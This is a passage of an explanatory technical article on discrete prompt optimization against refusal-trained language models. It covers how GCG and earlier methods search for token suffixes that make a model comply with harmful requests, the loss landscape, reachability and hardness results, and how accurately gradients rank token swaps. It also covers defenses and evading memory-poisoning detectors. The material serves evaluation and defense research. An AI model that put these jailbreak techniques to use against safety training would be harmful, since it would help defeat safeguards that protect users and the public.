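# The search landscape of discrete prompt optimization against aligned language models

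## What is being searched, and what counts as success?

Discrete prompt optimization is the automated search for text that makes a language model produce a chosen output. Researchers use it to probe what models know and to audit them for faults, but most of the attention goes to its use in attacks. Companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, but appending a string found by this kind of search can sometimes get a model to answer one. Optimized prompts rarely look like language. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that they contain many nouns, punctuation marks and words that are rare in the training text.

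A language model processes text as tokens, each a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a large table of learned numbers selects one row, the token's embedding, which the rest of the network uses in its computation. That computation is smooth and produces a probability for every possible next token. The choice of input tokens is discrete, with no token three-tenths of the way from one word to another, and this causes much of the difficulty in searching for prompts.

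Refusal training teaches a model which requests to turn down. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional version as a binary decision, based on the prompt, either to comply fully or to decline outright. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so that a partial, harmless answer could score higher than a flat refusal. Under either scheme, training makes harmful replies less likely but not impossible, because a model assigns some probability, however small, to every sequence of tokens. A suffix search looks for text to add to the prompt that makes one of those replies more likely again.

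Most of these searches assume white-box access, meaning the searcher can read the model's weights. The searcher can then run a forward pass to get the probabilities and a backward pass to get the gradient, which measures how a small change in each input number would change the result. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, but a customer who uses a model through a company's interface does not.

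### The objective

Write $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ for a suffix of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$. Write $x(s)$ for everything the model reads before it replies: the system instructions, the request, the suffix and the fixed markers that open the model's turn. The search may change only $s$. Finally, fix a target $t = (t_1, \dots, t_H)$, the first $H$ tokens of the reply the searcher hopes for. The target loss is

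$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t \mid x(s)) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(t_j \mid x(s), t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

and the problem is

$$\min_{s \in \{1,\dots,V\}^L} \mathcal{L}(s).$$

Apart from notation, this is how Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, stated it.

An attacker wants compliance, which is not quite the same as a high probability for a fixed opening. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the attacker's goal directly as finding a suffix for which a judge, meaning a model or person who reads the reply, returns 1. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) write the goal as the probability of that verdict over all the replies the model might give. The verdict is close to useless as a search objective because nearly every suffix scores 0, so comparing two failures doesn't show which came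 closer, and a yes-or-no answer has no gradient. Judging also requires a reply, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this means generating it token by token and then propagating gradients back through every step. Computing the probability of a fixed opening takes a single forward pass.

The search can target just the opening of the reply, because a reply that begins by complying tends to continue complying. Carlini and colleagues saw this with toxic openings, and Zou and colleagues saw it with affirmative ones. Zou and colleagues chose as their target an opening that agrees and restates the request. A complete harmful answer would be too specific a target, since many other wordings would also count as success. If the target were only an agreeable first token, a suffix could produce it by changing the subject to something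 harmless.

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model that always picks its most likely next token will produce the target if the whole target has a probability of at least one half, which is a loss of at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The target's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can reach one half only if each token's probability does, and then no other token can be more likely. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The model will also produce a twenty-token target exactly if every token is the most likely choice at probability 0.4, which gives a loss of 18.3. A raw loss is therefore hard to interpret without the target's length.

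Results depend heavily on how success is defined. Zou and colleagues ran two tests on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model derived from Meta's first Llama. One required the model to output an exact harmful string, while the other accepted any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. An older search method, AutoPrompt, scored 25% on the first and 95% on the second. Most papers follow the looser standard and report the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which a judge decides that the reply complies. The rate is therefore only as reliable as the judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how early work judged replies by matching substrings and later work used another language model. They note that many of these model judges count any reply short of a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless. Low loss can also occur without real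 compliance, and the size of this gap depends on how the model learned to refuse.

### The size of the space

With a vocabulary of $V = 32{,}000$ tokens and a suffix length of $L = 20$, there are $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible suffixes. Du and colleagues put the number above $10^{100}$ for newer models, whose vocabularies exceed 100,000 tokens.

The basic move in a search is a swap, which replaces one token of the suffix with another. With 20 positions and 31,999 alternatives at each, a suffix has 639,980 neighbours that are one swap away. Two swaps at different positions can produce about 195 billion suffixes. Every suffix, including the best one, is at most 20 swaps from the current one.

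The number of possible suffixes, $10^{90}$, is a poor guide to how hard the search is. If each token's effect on the loss depended only on its position, and not on the other tokens, scoring the 639,980 neighbours of any starting suffix would reveal the best token for every position, and therefore the best suffix overall. This would take a few hours of computing for a small model. In practice, a token that lowers the loss in one suffix can raise it in another, and these interactions between tokens make the search hard.

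### A landscape small enough to print

Optimization researchers describe such interactions using the idea of a landscape. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) defines a landscape by a set of candidates, a function that scores them, and a neighbourhood, the rule that determines which candidates are one move apart. Here the candidates are suffixes, the score is the target loss, and each move swaps one token. If the search could change two tokens at once, the landscape would be different, even though each suffix would have the same loss.

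In an invented example that illustrates the terms, the suffix has three positions and the vocabulary has four tokens (a, b, c and d), so there are 64 possible suffixes, each with nine neighbours. Each row of the table gives the first two tokens, and each column gives the third.

| First two tokens | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| ab | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| ac | 7 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
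| ad | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| ba | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| bb | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| bc | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| bd | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| ca | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| cb | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| cc | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| cd | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| da | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| db | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| dc | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| dd | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The global optimum is ddd, which has the lowest loss in the table, 1. A local optimum is a suffix whose loss no single swap can lower. One example is abb, which has a loss of 2, while its nine neighbours all have losses between 3 and 5. If a search that accepts only improvements reaches abb, it stays there. Getting from abb to ddd requires changing all three tokens, and every route between them passes through a suffix with a loss of 5 or more.

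A search at the suffix caa is stuck in another way. caa and all nine of its neighbours have a loss of 6, and a connected patch of equal losses is called a plateau. By the definition just given, caa is also a local optimum, since no swap lowers its loss, but moving to a neighbour doesn't raise the loss either, and some neighbours have swaps that lower it. From the neighbour cad, always taking the best swap leads to cdd and then to ddd. From the neighbour cab, the same rule ends in abb. Since cad and cab have the same loss, a search at caa can't use their losses to choose between them.

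A stall is any stretch of search without improvement, whether or not the search has reached a local optimum. In the table, checking whether a stalled search has reached one takes nine evaluations. For a real suffix, the same check takes 639,980, so a few hundred failed swaps don't show that no better swap exists.

Ruggedness is the weakness of the correlation between the losses of neighbouring suffixes. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) gives the standard measure, due to Weinberger. Start anywhere, make random swaps, record the loss $f_t$ after each, and compute the correlation between losses $k$ steps apart:

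$$\rho(k) = \frac{E[f_t f_{t+k}] - E[f_t]\,E[f_{t+k}]}{\mathrm{var}(f_t)}$$

For the table, $\rho(1)$ is 0.18. If each position contributed separately to the loss, it would be 0.56, the highest value possible at this size, and the trap at abb could not exist. If the same 64 losses were assigned at random, it would be close to zero. The maximum rises with the length of the suffix, because a swap leaves all the other tokens in place; at 20 tokens it is 0.95. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbours would therefore mean a landscape nearly as smooth as possible in the toy example, but a clearly rugged one for a real suffix.

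*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) observes that ruggedness alone describes a landscape badly when much of it consists of plateaus. The measure is nonetheless also used in ordinary prompt-writing. *SAGE* (2026) estimates autocorrelation among prompts for benign tasks, using the distance between their embeddings instead of the number of swaps.

### From flipped characters to GCG

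Gradients were first used to choose swaps in attacks on text classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a model that sorted news stories by topic by changing single characters. Scoring every possible change exactly would have required a forward pass for each, so they used the gradient at the one-hot vectors to estimate the effect of every change from one forward and one backward pass. These estimates were enough to fool the classifier on more than 90% of the stories. The paper's conclusion already described the landscape of adversarial text as something the field did not understand.

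In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for one short sequence that would work on every input in a dataset. Adding a single word made one model relabel 99.43% of its entailment examples (pairs in which one sentence follows from the other) as contradictions. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same method for a benign purpose, searching for tokens that would bring out what a model had already learned. With their prompts, the language model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy and no further training, compared with 85% for a manually written prompt.

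Chat models at first seemed to resist prompt optimization. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used two of the best available methods to try to make Vicuna produce a few toxic words, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. The same year, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Much like AutoPrompt, GCG uses gradients to propose token swaps and exact loss to choose among them, but it considers every position in the suffix at each step, while AutoPrompt considers only one. That change raised the success rate on the exact-string test with Vicuna-7B from 25% to 88%. Both runs used the same model and losses, so AutoPrompt's failures on that test were mostly due to its search method.

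### Why evaluators and defenders study it

When a search finds no working suffix, either none exists or the search missed it. Carlini and colleagues warned against assuming that none exists, and GCG's success soon supported their warning. Rando and colleagues later judged discrete search on language models to be "extremely inefficient and close to random search", and observed that human experts still find attacks that the automated methods miss. If they are right, a success rate obtained by search is a lower bound on a model's weakness, and how loose that bound is depends on the landscape.

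The same doubt applies to any measure of how much computation an attack needs. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the share of successful attacks against the computation used, counted in FLOPs (single floating-point operations), and uses the plot to find the amount needed to reach a given level of risk. If an attack never reaches that level within its budget, the amount is recorded as infinite. An infinite value may mean that no budget would break the model, or that the search got stuck at something like abb and a fresh start would have freed it.

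Defenders have begun to alter the search landscape. Du and colleagues fine-tune a model so that suffixes containing certain rare tokens become local optima. A search drawn to these optima either settles on a suffix that yields only harmless replies or succeeds with one that contains the planted tokens, which the defender can use to trace it. Across three models and five attacks, the average success rate fell from 53% to 1% when traceable suffixes were not counted as successes. When they were counted, the attacks still succeeded 8.27% of the time.

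## Do successful token strings always exist, and how hard are they to find in the worst case?

How strongly a failed search suggests that no working suffix exists depends on how often the same search succeeds when one does. Call that share $r$, the detection rate, and let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that a solution exists. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{1-\pi r}$$

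Suppose there is a 50% chance that a solution exists before the search begins. If the search succeeds on 90% of solvable problems ($r = 0.9$), a failure lowers that probability to 9%. If it succeeds on only 11%, a failure lowers the probability to 47%. Measuring $r$ requires test problems already known to be solvable.

### Tests with a known answer

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues built such a test for two of the leading optimizers at the time, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA, which Jones and colleagues developed for auditing models, updates the prompt one token at a time. GBDA replaces the choice of tokens with adjustable probabilities and uses gradients to optimize them.

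The researchers built test cases with known solutions, because if they had chosen a rare output first, even brute force might not have found a prompt that produces it. They took fragments of Wikipedia text, placed up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2, an early OpenAI model without refusal training, produced next. Some fragments almost always get the same continuation. For example, the model nearly always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but if the context opens a square bracket just before the name, it may close the bracket instead. For each such fragment, the researchers made the rarest output they saw the target, so at least one sequence was certain to work. The optimizer had to find that sequence or any other that gave the same output. The targets appeared for one in a million sequences, and the optimizer controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. In some runs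 it could also use more tokens than the known solution had.

| Tokens allowed, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times | 30.6% | 9.5% |

With the same number of tokens, ARCA missed almost nine in ten solutions. These two methods' failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that it was robust.

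The pass rates are harder to interpret as a measure of search quality because they don't account for how much computation each search used. At a prevalence of one in a million, a million random draws would hit the target about 63% of the time, so random sampling with enough draws would beat both optimizers. The brute-force search must have been largely random sampling, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion sequences of just two tokens. Carlini and colleagues reasonably argued that a method that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to succeed on an aligned model, but a method that passes on GPT-2 could still miss suffixes that work on a model trained to refuse.

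They ended by conjecturing that a better text optimizer might make an aligned model produce harmful output. Part of their evidence came from models that also accept images. An image can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent works on it directly, and their image attacks succeeded every time. GCG confirmed the conjecture later that year. The figures in the table therefore describe older tools that have since been replaced by better ones, but GCG has also scored poorly on a test with a known answer.

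That test comes from *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025). They fed a hidden input of one to ten random tokens to a small model with 33 million parameters, and each method had to recover every token, in order, from the model's output. In one version, the method received the model's scores for every possible next token. Different inputs almost never give identical scores, so this search has a single correct answer. In the other version, the method received only 25 tokens of output text.

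The methods differ mainly in where they search. GCG and ARCA swap whole tokens. PEZ and PIA search among embeddings and convert the result to tokens, after which PIA also swaps tokens. SODA, which Skapars and colleagues introduced, runs gradient descent on blends of tokens and restarts periodically. The last method in the table is a separate network trained to predict the input directly.

| Method | Exact recovery from next-token scores | Exact recovery from text |
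|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Trained inversion network | 3.9% | 0.5% |

Skapars and colleagues tuned every method and gave GCG and ARCA roughly the same worst-case running time as SODA. So in most of the cases GCG missed in the first column, a solution existed that another method could find in similar time.

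Neither column estimates how often GCG misses a working attack suffix. Exact recovery is the harder task because only one string is correct, while many suffixes may get a model to comply. But a full list of next-token scores guides the search better than the target loss does. In the text column, several inputs can also produce the same text, so a search scores zero if it finds an input other than the original, even though an attacker would be satisfied with it.

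Recovery gets harder as inputs get longer, but much more slowly than the number of candidates grows. On the 33-million-parameter model, where each added token multiplies the candidates by 50,257, SODA recovered every three-token input, 98.5% of five-token inputs, 66.0% of eight-token inputs and 13.6% of ten-token inputs. Model size mattered less. At five tokens, SODA recovered 93.7% of inputs to an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 and 92.2% of inputs to the 1.5-billion-parameter version. It recovered 67.4% of inputs to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters but a vocabulary three times as large as GPT-2's.

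Skapars and colleagues also propose using such rates to interpret a failed search. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 iterations, so if it finds nothing in that time, they conclude with 90% confidence that no four-token input produced the output. But 90% is the detection rate $r$, and the probability that no such input exists also depends on $\pi$. If the probability that one exists was 90% before the search, it is still 47% after the failure.

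$r$ is hard to measure on a model trained to refuse. Random token strings almost never make such a model comply, so brute force can't supply a fair sample of working suffixes. The known suffixes came from earlier searches, so they are probably easier to find than the rest. A detection rate measured on them would be too high, which would make a failed search look more reassuring than it should.

### What a given number of tokens can reach

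A model gives every string nonzero probability, so the useful question is whether any suffix of a given length brings the target loss below a given threshold.

If the searcher may use any vectors instead of token embeddings, solutions exist very generally. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that transformers of the usual design are almost always surjective, meaning that for every output there is an input that produces it. Each block in such a network computes $g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN is a normalization step that keeps its result within a fixed size. To obtain an output $y$, the input must satisfy

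$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The right-hand side stays within a fixed distance of $y$, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some $x$ in that ball satisfies the equation. The argument works for any continuous $f$, so safety training doesn't change the conclusion.

The proof needs free control over the input vectors, and Jiang and Haghtalab point out that it doesn't directly cover token attacks such as suffixes, where the model also reads its own earlier output. A vocabulary has only a few tens of thousands of vectors in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the vector that solves the equation will almost never be one of them.

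For tokens, the evidence is experimental. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea of reachability from control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. An output is reachable with $k$ tokens if some prompt of at most $k$ tokens makes the model produce it. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a short Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. They used GCG for prompts of four tokens or more and a simpler greedy search for shorter ones.

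The article's actual next token was reachable in at least 97% of 5,000 cases on each of three models, and the 75 tokens that the model already ranked most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking, 46% were reached on Falcon-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters. A prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets that were reached, a token's original rank had little relation to the prompt length needed.

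A very low starting probability is therefore poor evidence that an output is unreachable, which matters because refusal training works by making harmful replies unlikely. But the targets here were single tokens, the models had no refusal training, and the prompt came before the passage instead of after it. The 54% of targets that the search missed include both unreachable outputs and ones a better search would have found.

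Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit from the other side, for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output for each position of the fixed text combines a contribution from that text with one from the $k$ tokens under the searcher's control. A desired output is unreachable if, at any position $i$,

$$\lVert Y^{i}_{\perp} \rVert > k\,\gamma_i$$

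Here $Y^{i}_{\perp}$ is the component of the fixed text's output perpendicular to the desired output, and $\gamma_i$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the controlled embeddings. The controlled tokens have to cancel $Y^{i}_{\perp}$, but each can contribute only a limited amount. Their combined limit grows in proportion to $k$, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs provably out of reach. The theorem can't certify a chat model as safe, because it covers one layer and an exact set of output vectors, while an attacker works through dozens of layers and only needs the right tokens to score highest.

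*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting argument to show that short hard prompts, which are prompts made of tokens, can't produce every long answer. An answer that meets a loss threshold of $\alpha$ has a probability of at least $e^{-\alpha}$. The probabilities of all the answers to one prompt add up to at most 1, so at most $e^{\alpha}$ answers can meet the threshold for each prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a threshold of ln 2, all the 20-token prompts together cover at most $2 \times 32{,}000^{20}$ answers. There are $32{,}000^{40}$ answers of 40 tokens, so fewer than one in $10^{89}$ is reachable. Nearly all 40-token answers are gibberish, though, and the count can't show whether any particular coherent reply is reachable.

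Yu and colleagues prove a second limit on short prompts, meaning those whose length grows more slowly than the answer's. As the answer gets longer, the effect of any such prompt on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero, because attention spreads over all the preceding text and the prompt's share of it falls.

This does not rule out successful attacks with 20-token suffixes. Suppose a harmful reply of 1,000 tokens is improbable only because of its opening, which has a loss of 20, and a suffix removes that loss entirely. The average loss falls by just 0.02 per token, but the probability of the whole reply rises by a factor of 485 million. Attack suffixes target the opening of the reply, where a short prompt has the most influence, and the model then tends to continue from that opening on its own.

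Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt can also be too long. Once it is long enough relative to the answer, a prompt that produces a certain answer to one query produces the same answer, at nearly the same loss, to every other query with the same length and last token. If $N$ such queries need $N$ different answers, no prompt that long can bring their average loss much below $\ln N$. With an attacker's suffix of this length, the content of the request would barely affect the reply, so the information in the reply would have to come from the suffix. The theorem guarantees that such a length exists for every transformer but doesn't give its value for any real one.

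Prompts with length proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least on transformers that Yu and colleagues constructed for the purpose. They also tried the three kinds of prompt on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a generic instruction to give a proof step by step, the largest of their four models solved 59 problems on the first attempt, the same number as with no prompt. With an outline of each solution, about a tenth as long as the full answer, it solved 84. With all 90 outlines joined into one long prompt, it solved 77. The outlines contained the key ideas of the solutions and the generic instruction did not, so the gain may come more from content than from length. The effect of suffix length on attacks in practice has to be measured.

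### Finding a prompt in the worst case

Even when a working prompt exists, every method for finding it might take impractically long on some models. Yu and colleagues made this precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with their size. A method counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

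Given a transformer, a set of queries with desired answers, a loss threshold $\alpha$ and two constants $c$ and $d$, their problem is to decide whether a prompt of at most $cH^d$ tokens can bring the average loss to $\alpha$ or below. Here $H$ is the length of the longest answer, so the limit on prompt length is polynomial in $H$.

Yu and colleagues proved that the prompt problem is NP-complete, and that finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is fast to check. The prompt problem is in NP because running the model on a proposed prompt gives the loss. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

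The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. The reduction turns any instance of 3-SAT into a prompt problem with the same answer. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true or false to each variable makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables, or their negations, by "or". For example, the two clauses "A or not B or C" and "not A or B or C" both hold if A and B are true and C is false.

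For a formula with $N$ variables and $M$ clauses, the construction works as follows:

1. The vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause. The only query is the first clause's token, and the desired answer is the list of the remaining clause tokens in order.
2. The prompt represents a choice of true and false by how often each token occurs. If a variable's token makes up at least $1/N$ of the text, the variable is true. If the token is absent or very rare, the variable is false.
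3. The transformer's attention layer averages over the text, which gives the frequency of every token. The next layer uses these frequencies to check one clause at each step of the answer. The correct next token gets the highest score only if that clause is true.
4. The threshold is ln 2. If every clause is true, each correct token has a probability close to 1 and the total loss stays below the threshold. If a clause is false, the correct token at that step is not the most likely one, so its probability is below one half and the loss exceeds ln 2.

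A prompt that meets the threshold exists when the formula has a solution. The construction doesn't cover the two assignments that make every variable true or every variable false, but these are easy to check directly. A fast method for the prompt problem would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Since the construction needs only one query and one answer, the problem is NP-complete even for a single pair.

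*MEMSAD* (2026) traces the difficulty of a related problem to the use of discrete tokens. The problem is to edit as few tokens as possible in text planted in an AI agent's memory so that the text evades a detector. If the attacker could use any vectors in place of tokens, the problem would be convex, and so comparatively easy, within any region where the network behaves linearly. Restricting the choice to real tokens makes it NP-hard.

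These worst-case results do not show that any particular model is hard to attack. NP-completeness means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance, assuming P ≠ NP, and the instances in the proof are transformers built by hand to check logical formulas. Training on text produces very different weights, and the proof gives no reason to think that finding a suffix for a trained model is like solving a hard formula. Even for 3-SAT, many instances are easy, and engineers routinely solve huge ones when checking chips and software.

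The theorem also concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit. For one model with a fixed vocabulary and a 20-token suffix, the number of candidates is huge but constant, and NP-completeness doesn't determine how many of them a good search must try. The theorem also requires an exact answer fixed in advance, whereas an attacker can accept any of many compliant replies. Yu and colleagues caution that their hardness results for optimization concern the best possible prompt and don't extend to the locally optimal prompts that gradient-based methods usually find. GCG's 88% success rate on exact strings with Vicuna-7B doesn't conflict with the proof.

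The proof also implies that when a model has no working suffix, there isn't always a short proof of that, unless another widely held belief about NP is wrong. If a suffix does work, anyone with the model can confirm it by checking its loss in one forward pass. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. For an idealized class of these transformers, no algorithm can decide this in every case if texts can be any length. Limiting the length makes the question decidable, but it is still NP-complete if the size of the problem counts every token the limit allows. With the limited numerical precision of real hardware, an algorithm can decide it for texts of any length, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every case.

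## How well does the gradient predict the effect of changing one token?

Worst-case theorems don't establish how much a trained model can guide a search. Computing the exact loss for all 639,980 single-token swaps in a 20-token suffix takes hours, but the gradient gives an estimate for every swap with about as much compute as a few loss evaluations. GCG and its relatives rely on this estimate to choose which swaps to try, so its accuracy affects what they find.

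### Scoring every swap in one pass

Let $z_i$ be the one-hot vector at position $i$ of the suffix, and let $E_v$ be the embedding of token $v$. The network works from the vector

$$u_i = \sum_{v=1}^{V} z_{iv} E_v$$

When $z_i$ contains a single 1, the sum picks out one token's embedding. The sum also has a value for any other list of numbers, so the loss has a derivative with respect to each entry of $z_i$, even though only one-hot vectors correspond to real text. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $u_i$. By the chain rule,

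$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{iv}} = g_i \cdot E_v$$

This coordinate is the rate at which the loss changes as one adds a little of token $v$'s embedding to the vector already there. A swap adds all of the new embedding and removes all of the old one, so the estimated change is the difference between two coordinates:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(s_i \to v) \approx g_i \cdot E_v - g_i \cdot E_{s_i} = g_i \cdot (E_v - E_{s_i})$$

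The first-order estimate of how a swap changes the loss is the dot product of the gradient with the candidate token's embedding, minus its dot product with the current token's embedding. For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the gradient is (2, −1), the current token's embedding is (1, 1) and the candidate's is (0, 2). The dot products are 1 for the current token and −2 for the candidate, so the estimate predicts that the swap will lower the loss by 3.

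One backward pass produces $g_i$ for all 20 positions. Multiplying these 20 vectors by the table of 32,000 embeddings gives 640,000 numbers, one for every token at every position. Twenty of them are for the tokens already in place, and the rest are scores for the possible swaps. For a model with billions of parameters, this multiplication takes far less computation than a forward pass.

At any one position, the subtracted term $g_i \cdot E_{s_i}$ is the same for every candidate, so a search can rank the candidates there by their raw coordinates without changing the order. It can't compare raw coordinates across positions, because the subtracted term differs between them.

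The same first-order estimate has uses outside attacks. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to reward models, which grade a language model's replies during training, to estimate how much each token contributed to the grade. Calculating the contributions exactly requires replacing each token in turn and running a forward pass each time, while the estimate covers the whole reply with a single backward pass.

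### Proposing by gradient, checking by loss

GCG uses the estimate only to decide which swaps deserve an exact check. Each step has four parts:

1. A forward and a backward pass give the estimates for all swaps.
2. At each position, the search shortlists the tokens with the lowest estimates, 256 of them in the original setting.
3. It draws a batch of swaps at random from the shortlists, 512 in the original setting.
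4. A forward pass for each suffix in the batch gives its exact loss, and the suffix with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step.

The shortlists together hold 5,120 swaps, or 0.8% of the suffix's neighbours, and the batch covers at most a tenth of those. Over 500 steps, the batches require 256,000 exact evaluations for each harmful request, according to *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024). The lowest-loss suffix in each batch replaces the current suffix even when its loss is higher than the current suffix's.

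Because of the exact check, overrating a swap does much less harm than underrating it so badly that it misses the shortlist. Overrating wastes one forward pass, but a swap left off the shortlist goes untested at least until some other change to the suffix produces new estimates. GCG can therefore work with a poor ranking as long as enough useful swaps make the shortlists.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, interpret these methods as successive responses to inaccurate estimates. HotFlip tests only the token with the best estimate. AutoPrompt and GCG test many candidates, and Wu and colleagues argue that they need such large batches because the estimates are unreliable. They also say AutoPrompt is more accurate because it uses gradients with respect to the embeddings, while HotFlip and GCG use gradients with respect to the one-hot vectors. Both gradients rank the tokens at a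 position identically, so the derivation above gives no reason to expect a difference, and the change that matters is that AutoPrompt and GCG test more candidates than HotFlip.

Every accepted swap also makes the old estimates obsolete, because the token at one position affects the gradient at all the others. Adding the estimates for two swaps doesn't reliably predict the effect of making both, because a first-order estimate leaves out the interactions between tokens that make the search hard.

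### Why the estimate goes wrong

Taylor's theorem gives the error exactly. Write $\delta = E_v - E_{s_i}$ for the jump from the old embedding to the new one. Then

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(s_i \to v) = g_i \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves, at some point on the straight line between the two embeddings. The first term is the estimate and the second is its error. If the curvature along the line never exceeds $M$ in size, the error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} M \lVert \delta \rVert^2$. Doubling the distance doubles the predicted change but can quadruple the error.

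Ordinary gradient descent handles this by taking small steps. If a step overshoots, a small enough step in the same direction will lower the loss. A search over tokens can't shrink its steps this way, because a swap has to go all the way from one embedding to another. Li and colleagues write the error as a term that becomes negligible relative to the distance as the distance shrinks to zero. This is correct, but it doesn't bound the error for a jump of fixed length. Training does little to help, because the network only receives the embeddings of real tokens and isn't directly trained to behave simply between them.

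A toy case shows how badly the ranking can fail. Let the loss have slope 1 at the current token and curvature 1 in every direction, so that moving a distance $r$ at an angle $\theta$ from straight downhill changes the loss by

$$-r\cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2} r^2$$

The estimate consists of the first term alone. Three candidate tokens then compare as follows:

| Token | Distance | Angle from downhill | Predicted change | Actual change |
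|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0° | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| B | 4 | 60° | −2 | +6 |
| C | 3 | 0° | −3 | +1.5 |

Only A lowers the loss, yet the estimate ranks it last. B's estimated improvement is four times A's because B is so far away that its distance outweighs its poor direction. That distance also makes the error in the estimate large enough that switching to B doesn't lower the loss. C lies in exactly the right direction but overshoots the minimum. In this landscape, a swap lowers the loss only if $r < 2\cos\theta$, so no token more than 2 away can lower it, whatever its estimate.

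The loss's curvature varies with direction and can be negative. When it is negative along the path from the old token to the new one, the swap gives a lower loss than the gradient estimate predicts, so a search may wrongly leave it off the shortlist.

First-order estimates can be fairly accurate for some changes inside a transformer. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested them on a gentler change than a token swap, shrinking the internal vector for one token at one layer by some fraction. It compared the predicted and actual drops in the log probability of the answer on eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems, using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the tokens and layers where the vector mattered most, the median drop was within about 10% of the prediction. However, a median can hide large individual errors, and eight solutions is a small sample.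 The effect of a token swap is also much harder to estimate, because a swap replaces the vector with a different one, while shrinking only moves it along its own direction.

### How well the ranking holds up

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Li and colleagues tested the ranking directly. They ran GCG for 100 steps on a suffix of a single token. Every ten steps they took the 64 tokens with the best estimates, computed the exact loss for each, and compared the two orders. This produced 640 pairs of ranks. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient,

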